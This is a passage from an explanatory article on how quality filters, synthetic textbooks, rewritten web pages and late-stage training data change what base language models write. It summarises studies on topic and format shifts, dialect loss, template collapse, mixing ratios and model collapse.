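Both filters change the proportions of recipes and news stories in the data, although neither has a target for them. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured these changes with WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts every page into one of 24 topics, such as health or games, and separately into one of 24 formats, such as a tutorial or a comment section. The researchers had a large Llama model label 80,000 pages and trained small classifiers to copy its labels. They found that a page's topic gives little information about its format.

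They applied the classifiers to 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text, then took the 30 billion tokens that each quality filter scored highest. These are the shares of some categories before and after, in percent:

| Category | All pages | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
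| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

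Each filter kept 15% of the tokens, so the table also shows how much of each category it kept. The FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 63% of the text in knowledge articles, 8% of that in comment sections and 2% of that in user reviews.

The two filters have similar effects on the shares of shopping and science pages but opposite effects on conversation and fiction. The DCLM filter nearly triples the share of creative writing and raises the share of comment sections by half, while the FineWeb-Edu filter reduces both. The DCLM examples include many conversational explanations and presumably some stories, which could account for the difference. Because the filters select quite different collections of web pages as "high quality", models trained on them should write different things when given no topic.

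Style affects the scores even when the information stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the content. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages moved from below the threshold of 3 to above it. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked. The rewriting model may have improved some pages, which would justify part of the increase. But a filter that favors an encyclopedic tone will produce a corpus with more of that tone, and a model trained on that corpus will write in it more often.

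Some of the leniency comes from the original Llama scores. Three people each scored 100 pages using the same rules as Llama, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

### How much of the benefit comes from the mixture

Filters change the mixture of topics and formats so much that this change may explain most of their effect. To test this, Wettig and colleagues measured the share of each combination of topic and format in the filtered text, then drew pages at random from the unfiltered corpus in the same proportions. The new selection could therefore include pages with low filter scores. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection and averaged its accuracy on nine question-answering tests.

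| Training pages | Average accuracy | Share of the filter's gain | Perplexity on unfiltered pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 51.6% | | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2% | 100% | 14.7 |
| Same topics and formats, random pages | 53.8% | 84% | 12.9 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1% | 100% | 14.0 |
| Same topics and formats, random pages | 52.8% | 35% | 12.5 |

Copying the FineWeb-Edu filter's mixture of topics and formats kept 84% of its gain. Copying the topics alone kept 29%, and the formats alone 33%, so both matter. The whole gain is only 2.6 percentage points, so these percentages are rough, but the contrast with the DCLM filter is large. The DCLM filter evidently does more to pick good pages within each category.

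The mixture looks less important in the last column. Differences in loss on the unfiltered pages show how far each model has moved away from them. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by 0.19 per token, while copying the mixture raised it by 0.06, about a third as much. Although the change in categories produced most of the benchmark gain, most of the change in the text came from the choice of pages within each category. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu should therefore write knowledge articles more often than a model trained on ordinary web pages, and the articles themselves should also be different.

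### From the filtered corpus to the model's output

The direct evidence that these differences reach a model's output comes from Mansour and Heckel's classifier. It matched generated texts to the right training corpus 89.15% of the time, almost as often as it matched real documents to theirs (89.76%). Two of the three models that generated the texts were trained on the output of the filters described above. DCLM-7B was trained mainly on pages that the DCLM filter selected, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters was trained on FineWeb-Edu. The third, Falcon-7B, was trained on RefinedWeb, a web corpus cleaned by rules without a quality classifier.

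The paper's sample texts are consistent with how each model's training data was filtered. Falcon-7B wrote an estate agent's listing for a house in Langley, a kind of page that the FineWeb-Edu filter makes rarer. DCLM-7B wrote a post with numbered steps by someone who had failed several times to finish a graphing exercise. The FineWeb-Edu model wrote a medical explainer about malformed blood vessels in the brain. It defined a type of malformation that people acquire during life, then stated that this type is usually present at birth. The filter had selected for an educational style, and the model could reproduce that style without getting the facts right.

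Two details of the experiment probably raised the score. Each generated text began with a token drawn from the first tokens of that model's training documents, which gave the classifier a small clue. DCLM-7B's training data also included extra code and mathematics, and a final phase of training used 30% mathematical data, so the DCLM corpus isn't the only influence on what the model writes.

A larger problem is that the three corpora differ in more than their quality filters. The DCLM developers extracted text from web pages with a program that very often puts a blank line between sentences. A classifier can tell DCLM text from any of six other web corpora at least 97% of the time, and these line breaks are an obvious cue that would be there even if the developers had kept pages at random. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a cleaner comparison because FineWeb-Edu is a filtered subset of FineWeb.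 On real documents from that pair, the classifier reached 78% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). Mansour and Heckel did not test generated text for this pair, so the 89.15% measures the combined effect of extraction, cleaning rules and quality filters.

A closer analysis of the cues compares C4 and FineWeb, which differ mostly in their cleaning rules. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on each version of the text.

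| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Reworded by GPT-4o-mini, with the same layout | 83.2% |
| Without line breaks, list markers and extra spaces | 72.4% |
| Reworded by GPT-4o-mini, with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Changing the words while keeping the layout hardly lowered the score, but removing the layout lowered it by 15 points. Formatting is therefore the stronger cue for these two corpora. C4's rules may explain why, because they delete every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which removes most headings and menu items. FineWeb's developers left that rule out because it would have removed about 30% of the tokens. C4 also drops every page that contains a curly bracket, so a model trained only on C4 would rarely see program code.

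Content still matters, since word counts alone are enough to beat guessing by 13 points. It matters more for corpora filtered with a quality classifier. Mansour and Heckel used GPT-4o-mini to sort samples of the corpora into 13 themes. FineWeb-Edu had many more texts about science and education, and both FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM corpus had much less advertising than C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb.

### What filters remove

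Advertising is the least controversial loss from filtering. Product pages, user reviews and spam make up 15.6% of the unfiltered pages in the study by Wettig and colleagues, but 4.8% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 5.4% after the DCLM filter. A model trained on either filtered set should write far fewer product descriptions unprompted, and may also be worse at writing them on request.

Hugging Face's developers checked what else their filter made worse by testing models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu on many kinds of text. The table gives the models' perplexities, where lower is better.

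| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets labelled white | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets labelled African American | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filter made the model better at scholarly text and code, slightly worse at books, and much worse at casual writing, with the largest decline on tweets. Before filtering, perplexity was already 2.5 times as high on tweets in African American English as on tweets labelled white, and filtering raised the ratio to 3.0.

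*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched a dozen training corpora for documents in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. An automatic classifier found it in 0.03% of the sampled FineWeb documents, 0.01% of those from DCLM and 0.0009% of those from FineWeb-Edu. If a model's unprompted samples contain each kind of document in the same proportion as its training data, a model trained on FineWeb would start a document in African American Language about once in 3,600 samples, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu about once in 113,000.

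These counts are probably too high. When native speakers checked texts the classifier had picked out of C4, they found features of the language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. An educational filter would remove such lists too, so part of the thirtyfold drop may come from removing junk. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly, and most were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English, especially among social media posts and song lyrics.

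A prompt can still bring out a rare variety of English, but if the variety's prior probability falls thirtyfold, the opening must provide thirty times as much evidence for it to reach the same odds. A tweet-length prompt that would have been enough to make a model trained on FineWeb write in that variety may get standard English from a model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

Filters can also remove some groups of authors more than others. *AboutMe* (2024) studied this using website owners' descriptions of themselves. The share of such pages by individuals, a category in WebOrganizer, falls from 1.1% to 0.2% under the FineWeb-Edu filter and to 0.4% under the DCLM filter.

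The losses depend on the filter, though, and a strict filter can evidently leave plenty of variety in a corpus. Fiction and comment sections do well under the DCLM filter. In a test by Mansour and Heckel, a small model trained on DCLM text had a perplexity of 42.2 on a broad benchmark that includes Twitter, Reddit and code, compared with 54.3 when trained on unfiltered FineWeb and 66.3 when trained on FineWeb-Edu.

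### The case for filtering

Developers filter web pages because it raises scores on the tests they care about. In Hugging Face's comparison of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens each, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The FineWeb-Edu model also needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of a model trained on another open web corpus, which is a strong reason to filter for a developer with a fixed budget.

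The FineWeb-Edu filter doesn't improve scores on every test. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 56.0% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday scene. The gains are largest on exams, and the filter's scoring rules favor text much like exam preparation material.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that the advantage of filtering disappears with enough computing power. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on the sample and on each version, in some cases for hundreds of passes or more. Small models did best on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text, measured by average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu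 and a set of synthetic textbooks. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped large models.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so its models were trained on the same text many times. This resembles the situation of a developer who is running out of web pages, but most developers aren't there yet. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on its filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, four million times fewer.

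Even with a low loss, the unfiltered model's unprompted text would be unpleasant to read. Only 28% of the tokens in the pool passed a filter for English, and only 13% passed the full set of cleaning rules. A model that matched this pool would write mostly in other languages and produce a lot of spam and broken page text. It might have learned more than a model trained on filtered pages, but it would need a prompt to produce text that reflects this.

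Recent projects use the filters in different ways. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, applies a DCLM-type classifier with an extremely low threshold to remove noise. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* includes a looser educational selection of 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times the size of the strict one. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) filters FineWeb-Edu a second time, for factual accuracy, engaging lessons and teaching structure. It keeps the 16% of documents that score above the median on all three. If the scores were unrelated, 12.5% would remain, so they seem to measure largely different things.

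Other developers tighten the filter as training goes on. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes an educational filter in the style of FineWeb-Edu that keeps the top 50% of documents in one late phase and the top 35% in the next. The model still trains on a wide range of web pages early on. But the data used last has the most influence on unprompted text, so the model's samples should resemble the strictly filtered pages more than those pages' share of the whole training run would suggest.

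## How synthetic textbooks and rewritten pages change what a model writes

A filter can only keep or discard a page, but developers can also have a language model write training text, which lets them choose its subject, format and tone. The mixture argument applies to this synthetic text too, so if a fifth of the training documents are lessons in the style of GPT-3.5, about a fifth of the model's unprompted continuations should be as well.

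*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, distinguishes two ways to make synthetic pretraining text. In the generator-driven approach, a model writes new documents from its own knowledge, usually working through a list of topics. In source rephrasing, a model rewrites existing web pages.

### Writing new textbooks

In 2023, the TinyStories project trained very small models from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. Microsoft trained its phi models, including the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5 of the same year, on textbook-style lessons, and according to DatologyAI they outperformed models up to ten times their size. Hugging Face released Cosmopedia, an open dataset of 39 million synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, in 2024. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open assistant model, wrote them from prompts that covered a fixed set of topics. The dataset has about 27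 billion tokens, an average of about 700 per document, so many of the textbooks can only be a page or two long.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made textbooks of this kind in two steps. They first gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model a web page and asked it to outline a ten-chapter textbook using the page's information. The prompt named one of four audiences: grade-school students, college students, experts or the general public. The model then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, with exercises and reference answers at the end. Chapters averaged about 450 tokens.

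One outline is for a textbook called "The Baltimore Orioles' Spring Training". It includes a chapter of injury updates and a glossary of baseball terms, so the source was probably a sports news story. The outline mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League, a minor baseball league, as one of the team's two main training fields. The model no longer had the source page when it wrote the chapter on facilities, so it could not check the outline for this error.

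### One page, rewritten twice

In source rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing page. WRAP (2024) had fairly small models rewrite web pages in cleaner styles or as questions and answers. The model takes most of its facts from the page, so it doesn't have to supply many itself. NVIDIA applied the idea to about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists five of the Nemotron-CC prompts, which turn a page into question-and-answer pairs, a textbook-like passage, a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase or a list of facts. The paper adds four other formats: a mathematical word problem with a solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, and a step-by-step tutorial.

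Kang and colleagues show how rewriting changes one page, a shop listing for a Porsche intercooler, which cools the air going into the engine. The original repeats the product's name three times, includes menu text such as "More Views", and gives the selling points in clipped phrases. It ends with a list of every model year from 1978 to 1989.

The first prompt was for a full article in Wikipedia-style English. The result has three paragraphs. The menu text is gone, the list of years has become a range, and the clipped phrases are now full sentences joined by "This, in turn". The article ends by calling the part an ideal choice for Porsche owners who want better performance, a recommendation that isn't in the original.

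The second prompt asked for a complete list of question-and-answer pairs. The model wrote nine, starting with the name of the product. One answer makes no sense, because the question is "What is the cooling area of the stock unit?" and the answer is "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The listing also includes the phrase "bolts in stock location". The model treated "bolts" as a noun and wrote a question about where the bolts go.

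A quality filter would probably have removed this page, since both filters in the last section cut the share of product pages by more than half. Rewriting the page keeps its subject but removes its format. A model trained on the rewritten versions would still learn about intercoolers but would be less likely to start an unprompted text as a shop listing.

### How much synthetic text open models use

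Most developers have since moved from writing new textbooks to rewriting existing pages. New textbooks are expensive to generate with a large model and limited by what that model knows. DatologyAI found that simple summaries of web pages worked about as well for training as Cosmopedia, which suggests that much of the benefit of synthetic textbooks came from packing more information into each token. The company sells data curation based on rewriting, so it has an interest in this result. It lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rewritten text.

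Developers seldom publish the share of rewritten text in their mixtures. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) comes closest. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's models, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. If the mix included each synthetic token once, synthetic text made up about 40% of it, but Arcee doesn't give the figure.

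Most of the totals NVIDIA publishes for its models combine rewritten pages with real ones. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divides web data into five groups, two of them synthetic. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web pages together supply about 49% of the tokens in the first three-quarters of training and 38% in the rest. Rewritten web pages alone must make up a smaller share, and synthetic instruction data is a separate category in the mixture.

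Other companies also train their models on these datasets. According to *Motif 3* (2026), NVIDIA's public releases make up about 70% of that model's 12.5 trillion training tokens. Olmo 3's developers, by contrast, held back most synthetic text until the last stages of training. Synthetic text is therefore a large part of several recent open models, but readers can usually only guess its exact share.

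Even an exact token share would understate how often a model starts to write such text, because rewritten pages tend to be short. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while pages in the DCLM corpus they came from averaged 1,243. With these lengths, a 30% token share works out at

$$\frac{0.30/708}{0.30/708 + 0.70/1243} \approx 43\%$$

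of documents. Niklaus and colleagues' own dataset, FinePhrase, has even shorter documents, with 486 billion tokens in 1.35 billion pieces, or 360 tokens each.

### Topic, format and the generator's habits

Synthetic data can change three things about a corpus. Let t be a document's topic and f its format. The probability of a document x is then

$$p(x) = \sum_{t,f} p(t)\; p(f \mid t)\; p(x \mid t, f)$$

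The last factor is how writers word a document once its topic and format are settled. Rewriting prompts are meant to change the format of pages and keep their topics, but rewriting also replaces the wording of millions of people with that of one model. New synthetic textbooks can change topic, format and wording.

In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example of new topics. They started from a Chinese national classification of academic disciplines, had a language model divide it further, and ended up with 15,387 fields. Models then wrote 686,000 textbooks, about 45 per field. About 7% of the fields are in medicine and 5% in agriculture and life sciences, regardless of how much people write about either subject online. The list has no fields for celebrity news or product reviews.

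Rewriting should preserve topics better, but it doesn't do so automatically. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compared the meanings of original and rewritten documents. A rewriting model with no constraint to stay faithful to the originals retained only 42.2% of their semantic distribution by the paper's measure.

Rewriting changes the format of the text most, because that is the purpose of the rewriting prompt. DatologyAI estimates that 2.7% of web text is conversational. If a third of the documents in a corpus were question-and-answer rewrites and the rest ordinary web pages, about 35% of the corpus would be conversational or question-and-answer text.

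To isolate the generator's habits, researchers need to keep the pages and the prompt fixed and change only the model. Niklaus and colleagues did this with models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, giving each one the prompt for mathematical word problems and collecting 10,000 outputs. With Qwen 3, 7,619 of the outputs started with "Problem:", while SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings.

These openings should carry over to unprompted text. If half of a model's training documents were Qwen's word problems and half were web pages, about 38% of its unprompted samples should begin with "Problem:", and greedy decoding would almost certainly begin that way every time. A model trained on the SmolLM2 version, which has the same topics and nominally the same format, would begin its samples in far more varied ways.

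Niklaus and colleagues call Qwen's behaviour "template collapse" and think it made the data less useful. In a smaller sample of 1,000 outputs, every Qwen text had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's output still scored higher on average across the four new formats, with 16.55 points compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen's. The variety may have helped, but SmolLM2's developers had also trained it to rewrite text. Across the wider set of experiments, the correlation between rigid formatting and benchmark scores was only −0.29, so rigid formatting explains a small part of the differences in scores.

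Developers try to add variety to synthetic text by changing the imagined reader or writer. Tao and colleagues combined four audiences with four styles, such as a tutorial for high-school students or an encyclopedia entry for researchers. This probably helps up to a point. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found that giving a model a persona made its vocabulary more varied, especially with larger models, but adding more detail to the persona made no noticeable difference.

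### What models trained on synthetic text write

There are few direct measurements of how models write after training on synthetic textbooks or rewritten pages. The best-known evidence is a remark in Microsoft's model card for phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter base model that followed phi-1.5. Microsoft warns there that phi-2 often adds irrelevant text and further responses after its first answer, and attributes this to a training dataset that is "primarily textbooks, which results in textbook-like responses".

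That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because any base model may keep writing after an answer, for instance with the next question on a worksheet. The textbooks would explain what phi-2 adds more than why it adds anything. The card also describes the training data as 250 billion tokens, made up of synthetic text from GPT-3.5 and filtered web pages, but does not give the proportions. Microsoft trained phi-2 on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the model went through this dataset between five and six times on average.

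The card also recommends three prompt layouts: a question or instruction, a chat between named people, and a Python function with a description to complete. It warns that slang and informal English may cause trouble. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a similar weakness with tweets.

Liu and colleagues sampled unprompted text from many base models and noticed that the phi and SmolLM models used more question words. They suggest that these models had trained on questions and answers. They don't give the size of the difference, and their list of question words includes "when", "where", "who" and "which", which are also common in statements. Across models trained on three known corpora, the frequency of question words in the samples correlated moderately (0.554) with their frequency in the training data, but this result has the same weakness as their other correlations.

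The researchers also print a piece of fiction by phi-2, in which two parents cook a meal. The sun is "casting warm rays across the quaint little kitchen", the parents' hearts are full of love and joy, and the knives move like dancing partners. Nobody has a name, and nothing goes wrong. The passage reads like a story written by an assistant model. If the style came from GPT-3.5, it has spread from lessons to fiction, though phi-2's synthetic data may have included stories like this one. This is a single sample that the researchers chose as an illustration.

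Researchers have measured the diversity of synthetic text itself more thoroughly. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), which studied responses for fine-tuning, models wrote responses about three times as long as people's, but their vocabulary grew much more slowly as the amount of text increased. The models' responses differed from one another in meaning almost as much as people's did, with an average difference of 0.951 compared with 0.971.

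The study of rewriting and faithfulness used a small model trained on human text to measure the perplexity of human and rewritten documents. Documents rewritten without the faithfulness constraint had lower perplexities that were closer together than those of the human documents, and they lacked the long tail of surprising documents. Training the rewriting model to stay close to its sources removed much, but not all, of this difference.

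These measurements describe the training data. A model trained on narrower text should also write narrower text, by the mixture argument. A proper test would train one model on the original pages and another on their rewrites, then compare the models' unprompted samples for tone, format and vocabulary. The controlled training studies have mostly compared losses and benchmark scores instead.

### Training on pure and mixed data

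In the largest of these studies, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered Common Crawl pages with encyclopedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites and new textbooks, using the Mistral model to write all the synthetic text. They measured the models' loss on human writing, including books, patents, court opinions, film subtitles and scientific papers.

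| Synthetic text | 100% synthetic | 67% synthetic | 33% synthetic | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style rewrites | About the same as web pages | Better | Better | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | About the same as web pages | Better | Better | 50% for small runs, falling towards 30% |
| New textbooks | Clearly worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Often under 5% for small runs, higher for large ones |

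The table compares results with those from training only on web pages. The textbook results are consistent with a model learning to write the kinds of text it sees. Textbook chapters contain little that resembles a subtitle or a court opinion, so a model trained only on them has a high loss on both. Adding web pages gives it examples closer to both.

The best share of rewritten text is less certain than the 30% figure suggests. The detailed search lists no proportions between 20% and 50%, so that figure seems to be an interpolation or to rely on the separate runs at 33%. It is safer to conclude that a substantial minority of rewritten text worked best.

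A mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster at large data budgets. To see why the speed-up depends on the budget, consider the formula that Kang and colleagues fitted to models with 1 billion parameters trained on D tokens:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

B, β and E are constants for each mixture, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If rewritten text lowers E even slightly, the mixture will eventually reach a loss that web pages alone can never reach, so the speed-up keeps growing with the budget. When fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, the formula predicted the losses at 200 billion to within about 0.4%. The researchers also extended it to 8 trillion tokens, which is a much larger extrapolation.

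Niklaus and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixing when they measured benchmark scores instead of loss. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The web pages in the mixtures came from the highest-scoring part of FineWeb. Training on those pages alone gave an average of 11.82 points, while training on DCLM, their best set of ordinary web pages, gave 13.77.

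| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The tutorials show the effect most clearly. Tutorials alone scored 12.32 and web pages alone 11.82, but an equal mix scored 14.30, so each must have supplied something the other lacked. Adding web pages mainly restored the scores on everyday language and common sense. Even when mixed with web pages, these formats scored below DCLM on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the plausible ending to an everyday scene.

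The two studies disagree about how much synthetic text is best. Niklaus and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 90% and found the highest scores at 60% to 80%, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Different generators and web pages may explain some of the difference, but the choice of measure probably explains more. Loss on human writing rises when a model moves away from how people write, while many benchmark questions look like the synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking data that matches the tests' format for better training data.

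Benchmark scores can also miss a change in format. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), researchers continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens in three versions: real web pages, question-and-answer rewrites of the same pages, or both. The average scores were nearly identical, at 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, even though the first two models should differ a great deal in what they write unprompted if the mixture argument is right.

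The quality of the human text in a mixture matters too. *DataOrchestra* (2026) tested two rewriting methods, RePro and REWIRE, that did poorly when models trained only on their output. When the best raw pages, as chosen by the DCLM filter, were mixed in, both methods did better than training on the raw pages alone. Mixing in random raw pages was less reliable and sometimes did worse than that baseline. The paper's own method decides how to treat each piece of text individually and leaves good passages unchanged.

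### Whole books and very small additions

Developers can cut up the same synthetic textbooks in different ways. Tao and colleagues tested this by continuing to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 8% of them from books. They tried five versions of the book portion and averaged the scores on 28 benchmarks.

| Book portion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic textbooks, each kept whole | 55.90 |
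| Sections of different textbooks joined at random | 54.89 |
| The same textbooks, each section a separate document | 54.88 |
| Human-written books from the original mixture | 54.81 |
| Separate rewrites of the source documents | 54.73 |

Only the complete textbooks scored noticeably higher. The other four versions are within 0.2 points of each other, and each average comes from a single training run. Joining unrelated sections into documents of the same length didn't produce the benefit, so the planned order of the sections seems to matter. In a smaller test with Llama 3 8B, whole textbooks also did better than randomly joined sections and human books.

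Splitting the textbooks into sections should change the model's unprompted writing much more than its scores. The textbooks average about 47,000 tokens, and in the paper's worked example each has 14 sections. If the other training documents average 1,500 tokens, textbooks make up about 0.3% of documents when kept whole and nearly 4% when split. Without a prompt, a model trained on the split textbooks would start writing a textbook section more than ten times as often as one trained on whole textbooks, even though both trained on exactly the same words. Tao and colleagues didn't sample text to check this.

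In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) studied the effect of a very small amount of synthetic text. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, then found nine grammatical patterns on which it did worse than chance. Each test item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, and the model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. For one pattern, the grammatical sentence might be "It was herself that Anna blamed" and the ungrammatical one "It was herself that blamed Anna".

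For each pattern, they trained a new model with 1% of the corpus replaced by synthetic documents in various genres. Sentences with the pattern appeared about 3,000 times in these documents. As a control, they trained another model with unrelated synthetic text as the 1%. Average accuracy on the nine patterns was 35% for the original model, 32% for the control and 57% for the targeted models. Accuracy improved on eight of the nine patterns.

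The control is important because the researchers had picked the patterns on which the model scored worst, and a bad score can improve by luck on a retest. It also separates the effect of the synthetic text's content from the effect of a model having written it. For the "herself" pattern, replacing 0.01% of the corpus raised accuracy from 37% to 72%. That portion contained about 30 examples, which the model saw 20 times each. The effect was less regular for some other patterns, and large models trained on trillions of tokens may need more examples.

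These tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, so they reflect what it writes more closely than exam scores do. A model can evidently learn a rare construction from a tiny part of its corpus. If a kind of document makes up only a small share of the corpus, the model is still unlikely to start one unprompted, but what it learned from those documents can affect its sentences in every other kind of text.

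### Narrowing and model collapse

If models are trained on other models' writing, small losses of variety could accumulate, a result researchers call model collapse. A 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of the original data.

Sampling settings alone can cause this. Kang and colleagues generated their synthetic text at temperature 0.7, with top-p sampling at 0.95. Suppose people continue a phrase in three ways, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each new model learns its training data perfectly. These settings change the probabilities to about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. If the next model trains on this text and uses the same settings, temperature lowers the rarest option to about 0.02. The other two then total 0.98, so top-p sampling removes a continuation that people use 10% of the time after only two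 rounds.

Mixing in human text puts a floor under the loss. Let $p^*$ be the frequency of an option in human writing, $h$ the share of human text in each round, and $g(p_n)$ the frequency that the model from round n produces after truncation. The next model learns

$$p_{n+1} = h\,p^* + (1-h)\,g(p_n) \;\ge\; h\,p^*$$

With two-thirds human text, the 10% option cannot fall below 6.7%, however many rounds follow. The model still writes it less often than people do, so mixing limits the narrowing but doesn't remove it. The calculation assumes that developers can still find text written by people. Web pages collected today include some written by models, so the true share of human text, h, is lower than the share of web pages in the mixture.

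Rewriting also gives some protection against repetition because every document starts from a different page. Thousands of textbooks sampled from one prompt would repeat the examples the model produces most often, but a model given a page about an intercooler has to write about an intercooler. Rewriting varies the topics more than the wording, as Qwen's 7,619 identical openings show.

Kang and colleagues discuss a 2024 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic text led to collapse in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on children's stories. In the experiments Kang's group ran, rewritten text caused no such decline at any scale they tested, and mixing it with web pages lowered the loss. Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a model of the same size as that GPT-2 with 1% of its corpus replaced by synthetic text, and its overall grammar scores generally held steady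 or rose slightly. Their test measures grammar rather than variety, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, but it makes a general collapse at 1% look unlikely.

New synthetic textbooks are more of a concern. The high losses in Kang and colleagues' textbook experiments resemble what the theory of model collapse predicts, especially with little training data. All of these experiments covered only one round of training on another model's text. In practice, developers use models trained partly on synthetic text to write the next synthetic corpus, so a narrowing too small to see in one round could add up over several.

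## How exam questions, instructions and chat text added late in training show up

Developers who include exam questions, instructions or chats in a base model's training data usually add them near the end. Olmo 3's late stage used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. A stage this short can still have a large effect on what the model writes without a prompt, because little training follows to overwrite what the model learned from it.

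### The learning rate and the mixture

Each training step changes the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of text. In its simplest form, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

where w stands for the weights, g is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the weights), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Large steps teach the model quickly, but they also partly undo what earlier batches taught it. Developers therefore raise the learning rate at the start of training, lower it gradually, and bring it close to zero in the late stage so that the model can settle. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it climbed to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and fell to a tenth of that by the end of the main stage.

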